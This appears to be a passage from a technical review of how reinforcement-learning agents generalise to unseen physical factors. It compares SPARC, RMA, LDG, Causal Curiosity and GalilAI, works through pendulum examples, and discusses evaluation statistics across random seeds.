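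| Agent | Information at test | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Current observation | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 81.9 ± 1.2 | 100 ± 0 |
| History input | Observation and history | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 86.7 ± 1.3 | 99.3 ± 0.7 |
| RMA | Observation and history | 97.1 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 3.2 | 100 ± 0 |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.9 | 100 ± 0 |
| True values | Observation and context | 90.9 ± 2.3 | 89.6 ± 2.5 | 85.3 ± 5.8 |

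On two of the three tracks, an agent without memory or context information completed laps with at least 95 per cent of the unseen cars, so most of those cars evidently needed no special treatment to finish. The agents differed more on the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, where the share of cars that finished was 7 percentage points higher with SPARC than with the agent without memory. SPARC's average lap time there was almost the same as that of the history-input agent, which trains on the history directly with reinforcement learning and never receives the true values. Both scored 1.120 relative to the game's built-in driver, where lower is faster and an unfinished lap counts as 2.

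The held-out cars are unusual in many features at once, so the results do not show whether any agent generalised over a single factor such as mass. A car may also count as unusual because it combines ordinary values in a rare way.

Grooten and colleagues also varied a physical factor more directly, training HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker under a range of wind speeds and testing them over intervals twice as wide, with five seeds. They describe SPARC as competitive with or better than existing methods outside the training range across the wind and racing experiments.

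### When true values help less than inferred ones

The agent given the true factor values was the fastest on all three tracks with the cars used in training, but it completed the fewest laps on two of the tracks with unseen cars. One explanation is that a value outside the training range is an unfamiliar input, even though the resulting motion may be familiar.

Suppose an agent trains on undamped pendulums with masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kg and motor gains from 2.5 to 7.5 N m. With length and gravity fixed, mass and gain affect the motion only through gain divided by mass, which ranges from 1.67 to 15 in training.

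| Test context | Gain ÷ mass | True values | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg, gain 5 | 2.5 | Mass outside its range | Inside the training range |
| 3 kg, gain 15 | 5 | Both outside their ranges | Same as the default |
| 3 kg, gain 2.5 | 0.83 | Mass outside its range | Outside the training range |

In the 3 kg context with a gain of 15, an agent that estimates the ratio from its motion can behave exactly as it does on the default pendulum. An agent given the true values receives two numbers larger than any in training, and its network may respond to them unpredictably. In the last row, the motion is new too, so the agent that infers the ratio also faces unfamiliar input. Giving the other agent the ratio instead of the two values would remove its disadvantage in the first two rows, but this requires knowing the equation.

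In the racing experiment, the agent given the true values also has no memory, whereas SPARC has a history of recent observations and actions. That history may help with things other than the car's fixed properties, such as a slide that has just begun. Testing an agent that receives both the true values and the history would separate the effect of missing history from the effect of unfamiliar values. If that agent did as badly as the one given only the true values, the unfamiliar values would be the likely cause.

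### A code organised by how the robot moves

In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed Latent Dynamics Geometries (LDG) around this distinction between values and effects. They argue that RMA can give very different codes to contexts where a robot moves in nearly the same way, because its target codes come from the physical values. LDG never feeds those values to the network. Its encoder reads the last 50 states and actions and outputs three to five numbers, depending on the robot. The policy receives these numbers along with the current state.

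Three training signals shape the encoder. The first is the reinforcement-learning error. The second is the error of a model that predicts the next change of state from the current state, the action and the code. The third, the contrastive loss, compares the code z_i of one recording with the code z_j of another recording from the same context:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/λ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/λ) ]

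Here sim measures how closely two codes point in the same direction, λ is a fixed constant, and the sum runs over all the other recordings in the batch. The loss is small when recordings from the same context have similar codes and recordings from different contexts have dissimilar ones. Training therefore requires information about which recordings share a context, but not the factor values.

Xu and colleagues tested LDG on four simulated robots. The returns below are averages over five training seeds. The second column gives the multiplier applied to the named factor's default value.

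| Robot and factor | Multiplier | No information | True values | RMA, inferred | LDG, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 0.5 | 778 | 625 | 3,092 | 3,154 |
| | 1 | 3,011 | 2,545 | 3,102 | 3,434 |
| | 2 | 809 | 2,747 | 563 | 1,349 |
| Walker2d, damping | 0.3 | 4,734 | 3,667 | 4,117 | 5,342 |
| | 1 | 4,696 | 3,389 | 4,139 | 5,320 |
| | 2.2 | 4,651 | 4,237 | 4,096 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah, mass | 0.5 | 5,375 | 6,542 | 7,123 | 5,999 |
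| | 1 | 5,753 | 9,589 | 9,281 | 8,022 |
| | 2 | 3,705 | 5,676 | 5,615 | 5,284 |
| Ant, damping | 0.3 | 3,443 | 2,011 | 1,567 | 4,797 |
| | 1 | 3,909 | 3,182 | 1,033 | 4,804 |
| | 2.2 | 4,228 | 3,122 | 666 | 4,789 |

The results reported by Xu and colleagues don't support a general advantage for inferred codes over true values in RMA, although they write that it often does better with inferred codes. In their table of results, the true values gave the higher return in 7 of the 12 settings, including all three on the four-legged Ant. Their example of better performance with inferred codes is a return of 4,930 against 3,389 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, but the table lists 4,139 for the inferred codes in that setting. In a separate test on five contexts within the training range, the two versions were almost equal on Walker2d, at 3,132 with true values and 3,194 with inferred codes, and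 both had standard deviations above 1,000.

LDG beat the agent without information in every row, but that alone is weak evidence that LDG used the factor. On Walker2d, LDG led by about 620 at the default damping and by between 600 and 700 at the other two values. The agent without information scored nearly the same at all three values, so it evidently did not need new behaviour to handle damping changes of this size. LDG's lead probably reflects better walking in general.

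The results for the hopper with altered mass are more informative. At half the default mass, the agent without information lost three-quarters of its return, while both agents that inferred a code kept almost all of theirs. The return of the agent given the true values also collapsed, as we would expect if it handled unfamiliar values badly. But at double the mass, that agent did best by a wide margin and the RMA agent, one of the two that inferred a code, did worst, so an unfamiliar input can't explain both results.

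It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test values were. Xu and colleagues say the altered factors did not vary in training, but they also say they trained all the networks with mass and damping multipliers from 0.5 to 2.0. If the second statement is right, the hopper test used the two ends of the training range and the damping tests went only slightly beyond it. The results may therefore concern either a factor that was constant in training or mild changes in one that varied.

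In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues trained an encoder with varying mass and fixed damping, then recorded its codes under several damping values. In a two-dimensional plot, the codes ran in order from low damping to high. They explain that greater mass and greater damping both make a body harder to move, so the encoder places an unfamiliar damping value where it would place a mass with a similar effect. They found that this fails when the factor varied in training has a much weaker effect than the new one. The plot shows that the codes contain information about damping, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses that information well.

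Treating damping as extra mass would cause errors when a pendulum brakes. Suppose a damping coefficient of 1 N m s is added to the default pendulum without damping. At a speed of 2.5 rad/s and full command, the damping reduces acceleration as much as doubling the mass would, and as much as an adversary's opposing torque of 2.5 N m would. When the agent brakes, damping helps the motor, and together they slow the pendulum at 7.5 rad/s². The motor would slow an undamped 2 kg pendulum at only 2.5 rad/s², so an agent that had inferred "2 kg" while speeding up would start braking far too early.

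Xu and colleagues also disabled one of each robot's motors partway through an episode, a fault that never occurred in training. They measured only the return after the fault.

| Robot | No information | True values | RMA, inferred | LDG, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 182 | 149 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 739 | 364 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,593 | 2,913 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant | 1,533 | −7 | 72 | 1,003 |

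LDG did best on two robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the encoder's ability to represent a dead joint as one with extreme resistance. On Ant, however, the agent given no information did best, and on HalfCheetah the agent given the true values earned the highest return. That agent's inputs had no entry for a dead motor, so it must have relied on a policy that tolerated the fault. Such tolerance may also account for part of LDG's success.

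LDG's results depend heavily on the lengths of its history and its code. Extending the history from 50 to 70 steps reduced Ant's return within the training range from 5,184 to 2,961, and using seven numbers for the code instead of five reduced its return at low damping from 4,797 to 1,045. The RMA agents used the same code length as LDG, so some of LDG's advantage over them may come from a length that suited LDG better.

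### What the agent pays to find out

An agent that is told the mass can use it from the first step, while one that has to infer it must first take an action whose result depends on the mass. Suppose the default pendulum hangs at rest, without damping. After a fifth of a second at full command, a 1 kg pendulum moves at 0.93 rad/s and a 2 kg one at 0.47 rad/s, so the two are easy to tell apart. At a tenth of the command, the speeds are 0.09 and 0.05 rad/s, and a noisy sensor might not distinguish them. A pendulum balanced perfectly upright needs no command, so an agent that balances it well learns nothing about its mass. Some methods, such as *Causal Curiosity*, therefore train an agent to seek out actions that reveal such factors.

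Near the upright position, a test push can leave the pendulum impossible to recover. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.05 radians to one side and the agent doesn't know that its motor is wired backwards. The agent pushes at full command to correct the lean, and the pendulum accelerates the wrong way. After a fifth of a second, the lean is 0.16 radians and growing at 1.2 rad/s. Even if the agent then reverses the command at full strength, the pendulum falls. If the first push had been at half command, the agent could still have recovered, but it would have learned less from the push.

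How much this affects a test score depends on the episode's length and when the factor changes. LDG's history of 50 steps covers 0.4 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the robot. In the test with a disabled motor, the agents first walked for 200 steps with all their motors working, so they did not have to infer the robot's ordinary properties and the fault at the same time.

When a factor changes during an episode, the history temporarily mixes evidence from before and after the change. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, the physics changed by up to 10 per cent every 200 steps, so the 50-step history was mixed for the first quarter of each interval between changes. LDG's return hardly changed on Walker2d but fell from 4,804 to 3,462 on Ant. The agent given the true values didn't have to infer the changes, yet its return on Ant fell by a similar proportion, from 3,182 to 2,290, so slow inference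 is not the only possible cause of LDG's loss. Recording the return separately for the steps just after each change and for later steps would show how much of the loss was due to slow inference.

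## Testing pairs of varied and constant factors

A policy trained only for return may never take the actions that would reveal a factor. Sontakke and colleagues developed two methods that search for such actions. *Causal Curiosity* separates training environments by a factor that varies among them. GalilAI uses the same kind of search to detect a change in a factor that was constant during training. Its tests cross one varied factor with one constant factor in a grid. The same design could also be used to measure how well an agent performs after such a change.

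### Searching for revealing actions

For *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke and colleagues used the three-fingered robot from CausalWorld. A planner proposes a sequence of six commands, and the robot carries out the same sequence in every training environment. The algorithm sorts the resulting trajectories into two clusters and gives the sequence this reward:

reward = gap between the clusters − spread of cluster 1 − spread of cluster 2

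The gap is the distance between the two closest trajectories from different clusters. The spread of a cluster is the distance between its two least similar trajectories. In each of ten rounds, the planner samples 30 sequences, keeps the best three and shifts its sampling towards them.

The invented numbers below show why this reward can favour lifting a block over pushing it.

| Mass (kg) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
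|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance after a push (cm) | 40 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Height after a lift (cm) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The best division of the pushes puts the lightest block in its own cluster. The gap is then 20 cm and the spreads are 0 and 12 cm, so the reward is 8. The lift raises three blocks to the same height and leaves two on the floor, which gives a gap of 20 cm, no spread and a reward of 20.

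If the blocks also differed in size, a poor grip might drop some of the light ones. This would increase the spread and lower the reward, so the search tends to select a grip that works for every size. Sontakke and colleagues argue more generally that when several factors influence the trajectories, two tight clusters are too simple to describe them, so a sequence with a high reward should isolate one factor.

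Their robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to separate them by mass, and to roll objects gently to tell spheres from cubes. The planner found a lifting action when it received only the block's height, and a pushing action when it received only the block's position along one horizontal axis.

The method handles factors one at a time. After the first split, it searches for a new sequence within each cluster, so three factors require seven searches and ten would require 1,023. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is exponential.

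### A transfer test on heavier blocks

Sontakke and colleagues then tested whether the cluster labels help an agent with a different task, moving a block to a goal position and orientation. The agent first performed the revealing actions, and its policy then received the resulting labels along with the current state. The researchers compared this agent with a generalist and a specialist, neither of which received the labels. They averaged each result over ten random seeds.

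| Experiment | Training masses | Training sizes | Test masses | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass varies | 0.1 to 0.5 kg | One size | 0.7 and 0.75 kg | Same size |
| Mass and size vary | 0.1 to 0.5 kg | 0.01 or 0.05 m | 0.7 and 0.75 kg | 0.05 m |

The agent with labels outperformed both reference agents, and its lead over the generalist was larger when size varied too. The only test size that Sontakke and colleagues list also occurred in training, so the test is an extrapolation over mass. Its mass–size pairs are new only because the masses are new, although the paper describes the test as covering unseen masses, sizes and combinations.

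They chose heavy test blocks because the robot was more likely to complete the task by accident with light or large ones. This was a sensible check on the test's difficulty, but testing two similar masses, both above the training range, shows little about how performance changes with mass.

Sontakke and colleagues attribute the specialist's poor performance to the difficulty of the test tasks, but the specialist may also have needed more training. The agent with labels did better, so the specialist's return was not the best achievable on these blocks.

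The labels also limit what the agent could have learned about mass, because each has only two values, such as "light" and "heavy". A 0.7 kg block that stays on the floor during the lift gets the same label as the heaviest training blocks, so the policy has no information to tell them apart at the start. The most likely reason the agent succeeded is that it learned one behaviour for light blocks and another for heavy ones, and the second still worked at 0.7 kg. This would be closer to recalling similar training environments than to learning how mass acts. The generalist's lower return is consistent with this explanation, because it had to use one policy for all masses.

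### When a second factor varies

In *Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity*, Arana-Catania and Guo (2025) measured how reliably this kind of search separates environments by a chosen factor. They tested five factors using a cube in CausalWorld: mass, size, gravity, lateral friction (which resists sliding) and spinning friction (which resists turning on the spot). In each experiment, ten environments had low values of the chosen factor and ten had high values.

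They scored the clusters with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that is 1 when every environment is in the correct cluster. Random sorting would score about 0.5. They also added this score to the reward, so the search used the true labels, which the original method does not have. Besides the original planner, they tested one that trains a neural network with PPO.

When only one factor varied and its low and high values were far apart, F1 was 1.00 for all five factors with both planners. It stayed at 1.00 even when the ranges were tiny, such as masses of 10.0 to 10.2 grams against 10.4 to 10.7 grams. On a real robot, sensor noise might hide such small differences.

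The gap between the two ranges mattered more. When Arana-Catania and Guo reduced it to about 4 per cent of each range's width, a separate score for cluster distinctness fell by about a quarter. Most environments were still in the correct cluster, and the lowest F1 was 0.90, for mass with the PPO planner.

The method performed worst when a second factor varied independently of the first. The table gives F1 scores for the original planner, then the PPO planner.

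| Factor to identify | Mass also varies | Size also varies | Lateral friction also varies | Spinning friction also varies | Gravity also varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | – | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | Not tested |
| Size | 1.00 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Lateral friction | 0.85 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.60 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Spinning friction | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 1.00 | – | 0.65 / 0.75 |
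| Gravity | Not tested | 0.90 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | – |

Size was easy to identify whatever else varied. The search identified spinning friction perfectly when nothing else varied, but found it almost impossible to identify when size varied too. A demonstration with one factor is therefore weak evidence that a method can isolate the same factor in a more varied environment. Arana-Catania and Guo did not tune the planners or report the spread between seeds, so differences between individual entries may be partly due to chance.

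They left out the pair of mass and gravity because the two partly counteract each other. This pair matters for GalilAI, which has to detect a change in gravity after training with many masses.

### How GalilAI detects a changed constant

Sontakke and colleagues released GalilAI as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at the AISTATS conference in 2022. The method determines whether a test environment is "out-of-task", their term for an environment in which a constant factor has changed. Here, A denotes the varied factor and B the constant factor.

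1. The agent trains in environments with different values of A and a single value of B. It learns to compress its experience of each environment into a code.
2. In the test environment, the agent computes a code from what it observes.
3. It collects the training environments whose codes lie within a distance ε of the test code. Sontakke and colleagues call this collection the belief set.
4. It searches for a sequence of commands that splits the belief set and the test environment into two clear clusters, using the same reward as *Causal Curiosity*.
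5. If the test environment ends up alone in its cluster, the agent classifies it as out-of-task.

The environments in the belief set all have the same value of B and similar values of A. If the test environment also has that value of B, it should behave much like the others under any sequence of commands. If its value of B is different, some sequence may expose the difference.

Suppose an agent is trained on pendulums from 0.5 to 2 kg, with a motor gain of 5 and the default damping, and then encounters a 1 kg pendulum with a gain of 2.5. Halving the gain makes a pendulum seem about twice as heavy, so the belief set will consist of heavy training pendulums.

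To tell them apart, the agent can set the pendulum swinging gently and then switch off the motor. Damping shrinks the lighter pendulum's swings faster, so after ten seconds they are about 61 per cent of their original size, compared with 78 per cent for a 2 kg pendulum. An agent that kept the motor running might never notice this difference. Without damping, the swings would not differ, and no search could detect the weak motor.

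The result also depends on ε. If ε is so small that the belief set contains only one training environment, any division into two clusters puts the test environment in a cluster by itself, and the agent always reports a change. If ε is very large, the belief set contains a wide range of masses, and the best split may separate low masses from high ones even when B has changed.

The rule can also mistake extrapolation over A for a change in B. Suppose the belief set contains blocks of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 kg and the test block weighs 0.75 kg. If a lift raises only the three training blocks, the test block ends up in its own cluster. The agent would then report an out-of-task change, although the constant factors have not changed. Experimenters should therefore state which test values of A also occurred in training, and count false alarms separately for new values.

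### The factor pairs and the results

Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI with blocks in CausalWorld and with three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker) in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator.

| Simulator | Varied in training (A) | Changed at test (B) | Training value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Block mass | Sensing frequency | 1.0 |
| CausalWorld | Block mass or size | Motor damping | 0.5 |
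| CausalWorld | Block size | Block mass | 0.5 |
| MuJoCo | Body mass | Wind | 0 |
| MuJoCo | Body mass | Gravity | −9.8 |
| MuJoCo | Ground friction | Body mass | 1.0 |

In CausalWorld, GalilAI raised no false alarms for any pair. It detected every tested change in sensing frequency in all ten runs. Changes in damping and block mass were harder to detect when they were small. The sensing frequency result is the least surprising, because a different frame rate alters every recorded movement regardless of the block's mass.

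In MuJoCo, wind was relatively easy to detect while body mass varied, and HalfCheetah had the best results. When friction varied in training, the method usually detected large changes in mass but did poorly at 0.8 and 1.2 times the default mass for HalfCheetah and Hopper. Gravity was the hardest factor to detect. Detection was weak near 9.8 m/s² and improved further from that value.

The learned actions help explain these results. On the project's website, Sontakke and colleagues show bodies that fall freely to test gravity, use themselves as sails to test wind, and stand on their hands to test their mass without much horizontal friction. Each action makes the effect of B large and the effect of A small.

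Free fall is an especially good test of gravity because mass does not affect it. In 0.4 seconds, a body falls 78 cm under normal gravity and 94 cm if gravity is 20 per cent stronger. This difference should be easy to detect in a simulator, so weak detection near the default gravity suggests that the search did not always find a clean fall.

Sontakke and colleagues say that the agent discovers Galileo's principle that falling bodies accelerate equally whatever their mass. The experiment shows that the search can find an action whose outcome depends on gravity and not on mass, but it does not show that the agent could use this relation to choose better commands under different gravity.

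### The neural-network baseline

Sontakke and colleagues compared GalilAI with a method that learns to predict motion. It trains one group of neural networks on a training environment and another on the test environment. Each network outputs a mean and an uncertainty for the next observation. The method then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single quantity predicted with the same standard deviation σ by both networks, it is

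divergence = (difference between the predicted means)² / (2σ²)

If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the method reports an out-of-task change. Sontakke and colleagues found that this baseline detected fewer changes and raised many false alarms.

The choice of threshold may explain much of this. They describe it as the mean divergence between the test and training networks over the first few random seeds. If they calculated it separately for each test environment, later runs would exceed it about half the time, whether or not anything had changed. If they calculated it from unchanged environments, about half of unchanged environments would still trigger a false alarm. A fairer baseline would use separate validation runs without a change and set the threshold at a level that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

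The comparison also changes two things at once, because GalilAI chooses its own actions and uses a different rule to reach a verdict. Applying GalilAI's clustering rule to random actions would show how much the choice of actions contributes, and training the prediction networks on the actions GalilAI found would show how much the clustering rule contributes.

### How to read the grid

The results appear as grids with the constant factor B on the horizontal axis and the varied factor A on the vertical axis. Sontakke and colleagues explain that the number in each cell is how many of ten runs with that pair of values ended in an out-of-task verdict. In an ideal grid, the column at B's training value contains only 0s and every other cell contains a 10.

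The captions instead describe the numbers as correctly classified environments, but the explanation in the text must be correct. If the captions were right, a perfect method would score 10 in every column, including the one at the training value, yet the CausalWorld caption also says that this column should ideally be 0. A reader who relied on the captions would mistake 0s in that column, which mean no false alarms, for complete failure.

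The invented grid below uses mass as the varied factor and gravity as the constant one.

| Mass ↓ / Gravity (m/s²) → | 5 | 8 | 9.8 (training) | 11.6 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The middle column shows one false alarm in 30 runs. The agent nearly always detects large changes (outer columns) but misses most of the small ones (columns next to the middle).

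A single accuracy figure would be misleading here. The agent gives the right verdict in 111 of 150 runs (74 per cent), but a detector that always reported a change would be right in 120 (80 per cent), because four of the five columns contain a change. An evaluation should report the false-alarm rate separately from the detection rate, and give the detection rate for each size of change.

### What ten runs can establish

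A cell can have ten detections in ten runs even if the method sometimes fails. If the runs are independent and the true detection rate is p, the probability of ten detections is p¹⁰. This is 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.69, the lower end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval. The same calculation for a cell with no detections gives an upper limit of about 0.31.

| Out-of-task verdicts in 10 runs | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
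|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

GalilAI's perfect result for sensing frequency is therefore compatible with a true detection rate of 70 per cent at any one of the tested values. A zero in the training column is also weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a method with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise none in ten runs about 60 per cent of the time.

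Small differences between cells are weak evidence of a real effect. With ten runs per cell, if one cell has ten detections, the other must have five or fewer for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts, gives a p-value of 0.033 for 10 detections against 5 and 0.087 for 10 against 6. If the experimenter searches a large grid for significant differences, some will appear by chance.

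Pooling cells can narrow the intervals, but only if the cells measure the same thing. In the training column, every verdict of a change is a false alarm, so the counts for all the masses can be added. With five masses and no alarms in 50 independent runs, the upper limit for the average false-alarm rate falls from 31 to about 7 per cent. Bringing it below 5 per cent would take 72 runs without an alarm.

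The counts for each mass should still appear beside the total, because all the false alarms could come from one mass. In the invented grid, the pooled rate is 1 in 30, with an interval from about 0.1 to 17 per cent.

Columns with different values of B should stay separate. Adding the columns for gravities of 5 and 8 would give 41 detections in 60 runs, or 68 per cent, even though the large change was detected in 29 of 30 runs and the small one in only 12 of 30. The experimenter should decide which cells to pool before looking at the results, because deciding afterwards would make it easy to combine a weak cell with strong ones.

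The runs must be independent too. Sontakke and colleagues report ten random seeds per cell but do not make clear whether each seed is a separately trained agent or a new search for actions. If the same ten agents produced all five cells of a column, the 50 verdicts would come from only ten independent agents. Because an agent with a badly organised set of codes might raise false alarms at several masses, the experimenter should then count the agents that raised any false alarm in the column. If none of the ten did, the upper limit on the share of agents that raise false alarms is still 31 per cent.

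### What the method needs at test time

GalilAI has to run its candidate actions in both the training environments and the test environment. With the settings from *Causal Curiosity*, it would try 300 sequences in each environment. A belief set of five environments would then require 1,500 trials, plus 300 in the test environment, all starting from the same position.

Returning to the same starting state many times is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that a pilot whose engine has failed might yaw from side to side to find out what is wrong. The pilot can do that once or twice, but can't return the aircraft to the same position 300 times. Some actions that reveal causal factors, such as the flips and headstands in MuJoCo, could also damage a real robot.

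A simulator could supply the training environments, and a real robot could be the test environment. But because a simulator never matches a robot exactly, and the search selects actions that reveal differences, it might put a healthy robot in its own cluster. Replacing the simulator with recordings from the healthy robot would avoid this, provided they included the actions the search has to compare.

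The search also goes beyond a strict zero-shot test, because it uses repeated trials in the test environment to choose its actions. An alternative is to learn a small set of revealing actions during training and perform each once at test time. This would require far fewer test trials, but an action that reveals differences in mass may not reveal a faulty motor.

Many other detection tests do not let the agent choose its experiments. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes benchmarks that change gravity, add wind from either side or alter the agent's body while a policy performs its task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) changes the dynamics partway through an episode by multiplying each change of state by a constant. A harder version applies the constant only when the agent takes one particular action. If the policy rarely takes that action, the recording will contain little evidence of the change. GalilAI's active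 search is meant to address this problem.

The multiplication is meant to imitate a change in mass, friction or motor strength, but it is not equivalent to any of them. For example, doubling a pendulum's mass halves the acceleration from the motor and leaves the acceleration from gravity unchanged, whereas multiplying the whole change of state alters both. Such a benchmark can compare detectors, but it does not show how well they detect a change in a particular physical factor.

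### Recording return in the same grid

GalilAI's grids show whether the agent noticed a change, but not what return it would earn afterwards or whether it could identify which factor had changed. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand control to a human operator when it detects an out-of-task environment. This can make a system safer without improving how the policy handles new physics.

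Detection can also be unnecessary when a change has little effect on performance. A 20 per cent increase in body mass, for example, may leave a walker's return almost unchanged. In *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022) train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in environments like those in training. They treat a violation of that bound in test environments as evidence that the environments have changed. This method doesn't flag changes the policy can handle, but it can give a warning only after the policy has performed poorly.

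A grid with both measurements would show which changes the policy tolerates and which failures the detector catches. For example, suppose the fixed balancing rule with strength K = 4 controls pendulums of three masses, and the motor gain was always 5 in training. With the default length and gravity, the rule works if the mass is below 0.4 times the gain. The table shows whether the rule keeps the pendulum upright, followed by an invented count of out-of-task verdicts in ten runs.

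| Mass (kg) ↓ / Motor gain → | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (training) | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Upright, 10 | Upright, 8 | Upright, 3 | Upright, 0 | Upright, 10 |
| 1 | Falls, 10 | Upright, 7 | Upright, 2 | Upright, 0 | Upright, 10 |
| 1.5 | Falls, 10 | Falls, 8 | Upright, 3 | Upright, 0 | Upright, 10 |

The detector's weak results at a gain of 4 are less serious because the rule works there for all three masses. Its misses are more serious at a gain of 3 and a mass of 1.5 kg, where the pendulum falls and two of the ten runs give no warning. At a gain of 7.5, the detector is perfect, but every warning is unnecessary for this controller.

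Without a detector, the pendulum would fall in 3 of the 15 cells, or 20 per cent of the runs. If the agent gave up control after each warning, it would keep control in 59 of the 150 runs, and the pendulum would fall in 2 of those, or about 3 per cent. However, the agent would also give up control in 63 runs where the rule would have worked. An evaluation should therefore report both the share of runs in which the agent gives up control and the return in the rest, because an agent could avoid all failures by never attempting the task.

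In real experiments, each cell should contain the actual return instead of "upright" or "falls", together with the returns of the nominal policy and a specialist. The experimenter should measure the policy's ordinary return in separate episodes, because a robot can't walk while it performs a headstand to test its mass. If the agent has to experiment and perform the task in one episode, the return should include the steps it spends experimenting.

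The specialist's return also shows that a warning could be useful even without a human operator, because the agent could switch to a stronger controller. At a gain of 2 and a mass of 1.5 kg, the balancing rule fails because its response is too weak. Raising K from 4 to 8 would keep the pendulum balanced if it started close enough to upright.

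## Repeating the test across random seeds

The ambiguity over GalilAI's ten seeds also arises in tests that measure return, because experimenters use "seed" and "run" for several kinds of repetition.

### Four kinds of repetition

| What the experimenter repeats | What changes | What the repetition helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with a new seed | Initial network weights, exploration and often the training contexts | How well the training method works |
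| The test, in another context | Mass, gravity or other factor values | How far the result extends across the factors |
| The test episode | Starting state and any random choices by the policy | How well one trained agent does in one context |
| The simulator's noise, with a new seed | Sensor errors and random disturbances | Whether the agent copes with that kind of noise |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an agent from the algorithm that produces it, comparing the agent to a single rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times would reveal a lot about that rat but little about other rats. Similarly, a thousand test episodes from one trained agent give a precise estimate of that agent's return, but the next training run may produce a much better or worse agent. *Let's Play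 Again* (2019) calls an agent with a particular training seed a "seeded model" and studies how much the scores of one such agent vary.

The seeds that generate game levels, as in Procgen, belong in the table's second row, and Benjamins and colleagues accordingly treat them as contexts.

Fixing a seed helps to trace a fault, but it does not replicate a result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a fixed seed does not show whether the method works with other seeds. It may not reproduce the original run either, because some computations on graphics processors vary from one run to the next. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines such sources of randomness one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that runs may not match bit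 for bit, but holds that conclusions must not depend on a single hidden seed.

### How much each kind of repetition helps

Suppose an experimenter trains S agents with different seeds and tests each one in the same K contexts, with E episodes per context. If the seeds and episodes are independent, the variance of the average return is

variance = σ²_seed/S + σ²_seed×context/(SK) + σ²_episode/(SKE)

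Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the agents' overall ability. The seed-by-context term covers agents that are unusually good or bad at particular factor values, such as one that is strong overall but weak with heavy pendulums. The last term covers the variation between episodes of one agent in one context.

With invented standard deviations of 120, 80 and 200, the formula gives these results:

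| Seeds | Contexts | Episodes per context | Seed term | Seed-by-context term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 2,880 | 64 | 40 | 55 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2,880 | 64 | 4 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1,440 | 32 | 20 | 39 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 14,400 | 320 | 200 | 122 |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance. Running ten times as many episodes hardly changes it because the first design already averages over 1,000 episodes, even though episodes vary more than anything else in this example. Doubling the number of seeds reduces it by about 30 per cent.

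The experimenter can calculate the standard error without knowing the three standard deviations, by averaging each agent's episodes into one number and dividing the standard deviation of those S numbers by √S. The result includes all three terms. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 8, even after allowing for differences in difficulty between contexts.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is wider than the standard error suggests, because five agents give only a rough estimate of how much the average varies from agent to agent. If the agents' averages are approximately normally distributed, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side with five seeds and 2.26 with ten. In the example, doubling the seeds narrows the interval from ±152 to ±87.

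The formula treats the 20 contexts as fixed, so the result applies to those contexts only. If the experimenter drew them at random and wants to make a claim about the whole range, another term is needed:

σ²_context/K

Here σ_context is the standard deviation of the contexts' average returns, so it measures how much the contexts differ in difficulty. If it is 150, the extra term is 1,125 and the standard error rises from 55 to 64. Because all the agents face the same 20 contexts, training more of them does not reduce this term, and a standard error calculated from one number per agent leaves it out.

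Reusing the simulator's noise can have a similar effect. An experimenter might use the same ten noise sequences for every agent and context. If each sequence shifted all the returns obtained with it by the same amount, the episode term would be 40,000/10 = 4,000 and the standard error would be 83. In practice, the effect would be smaller, because a gust that topples one agent may hardly disturb another.

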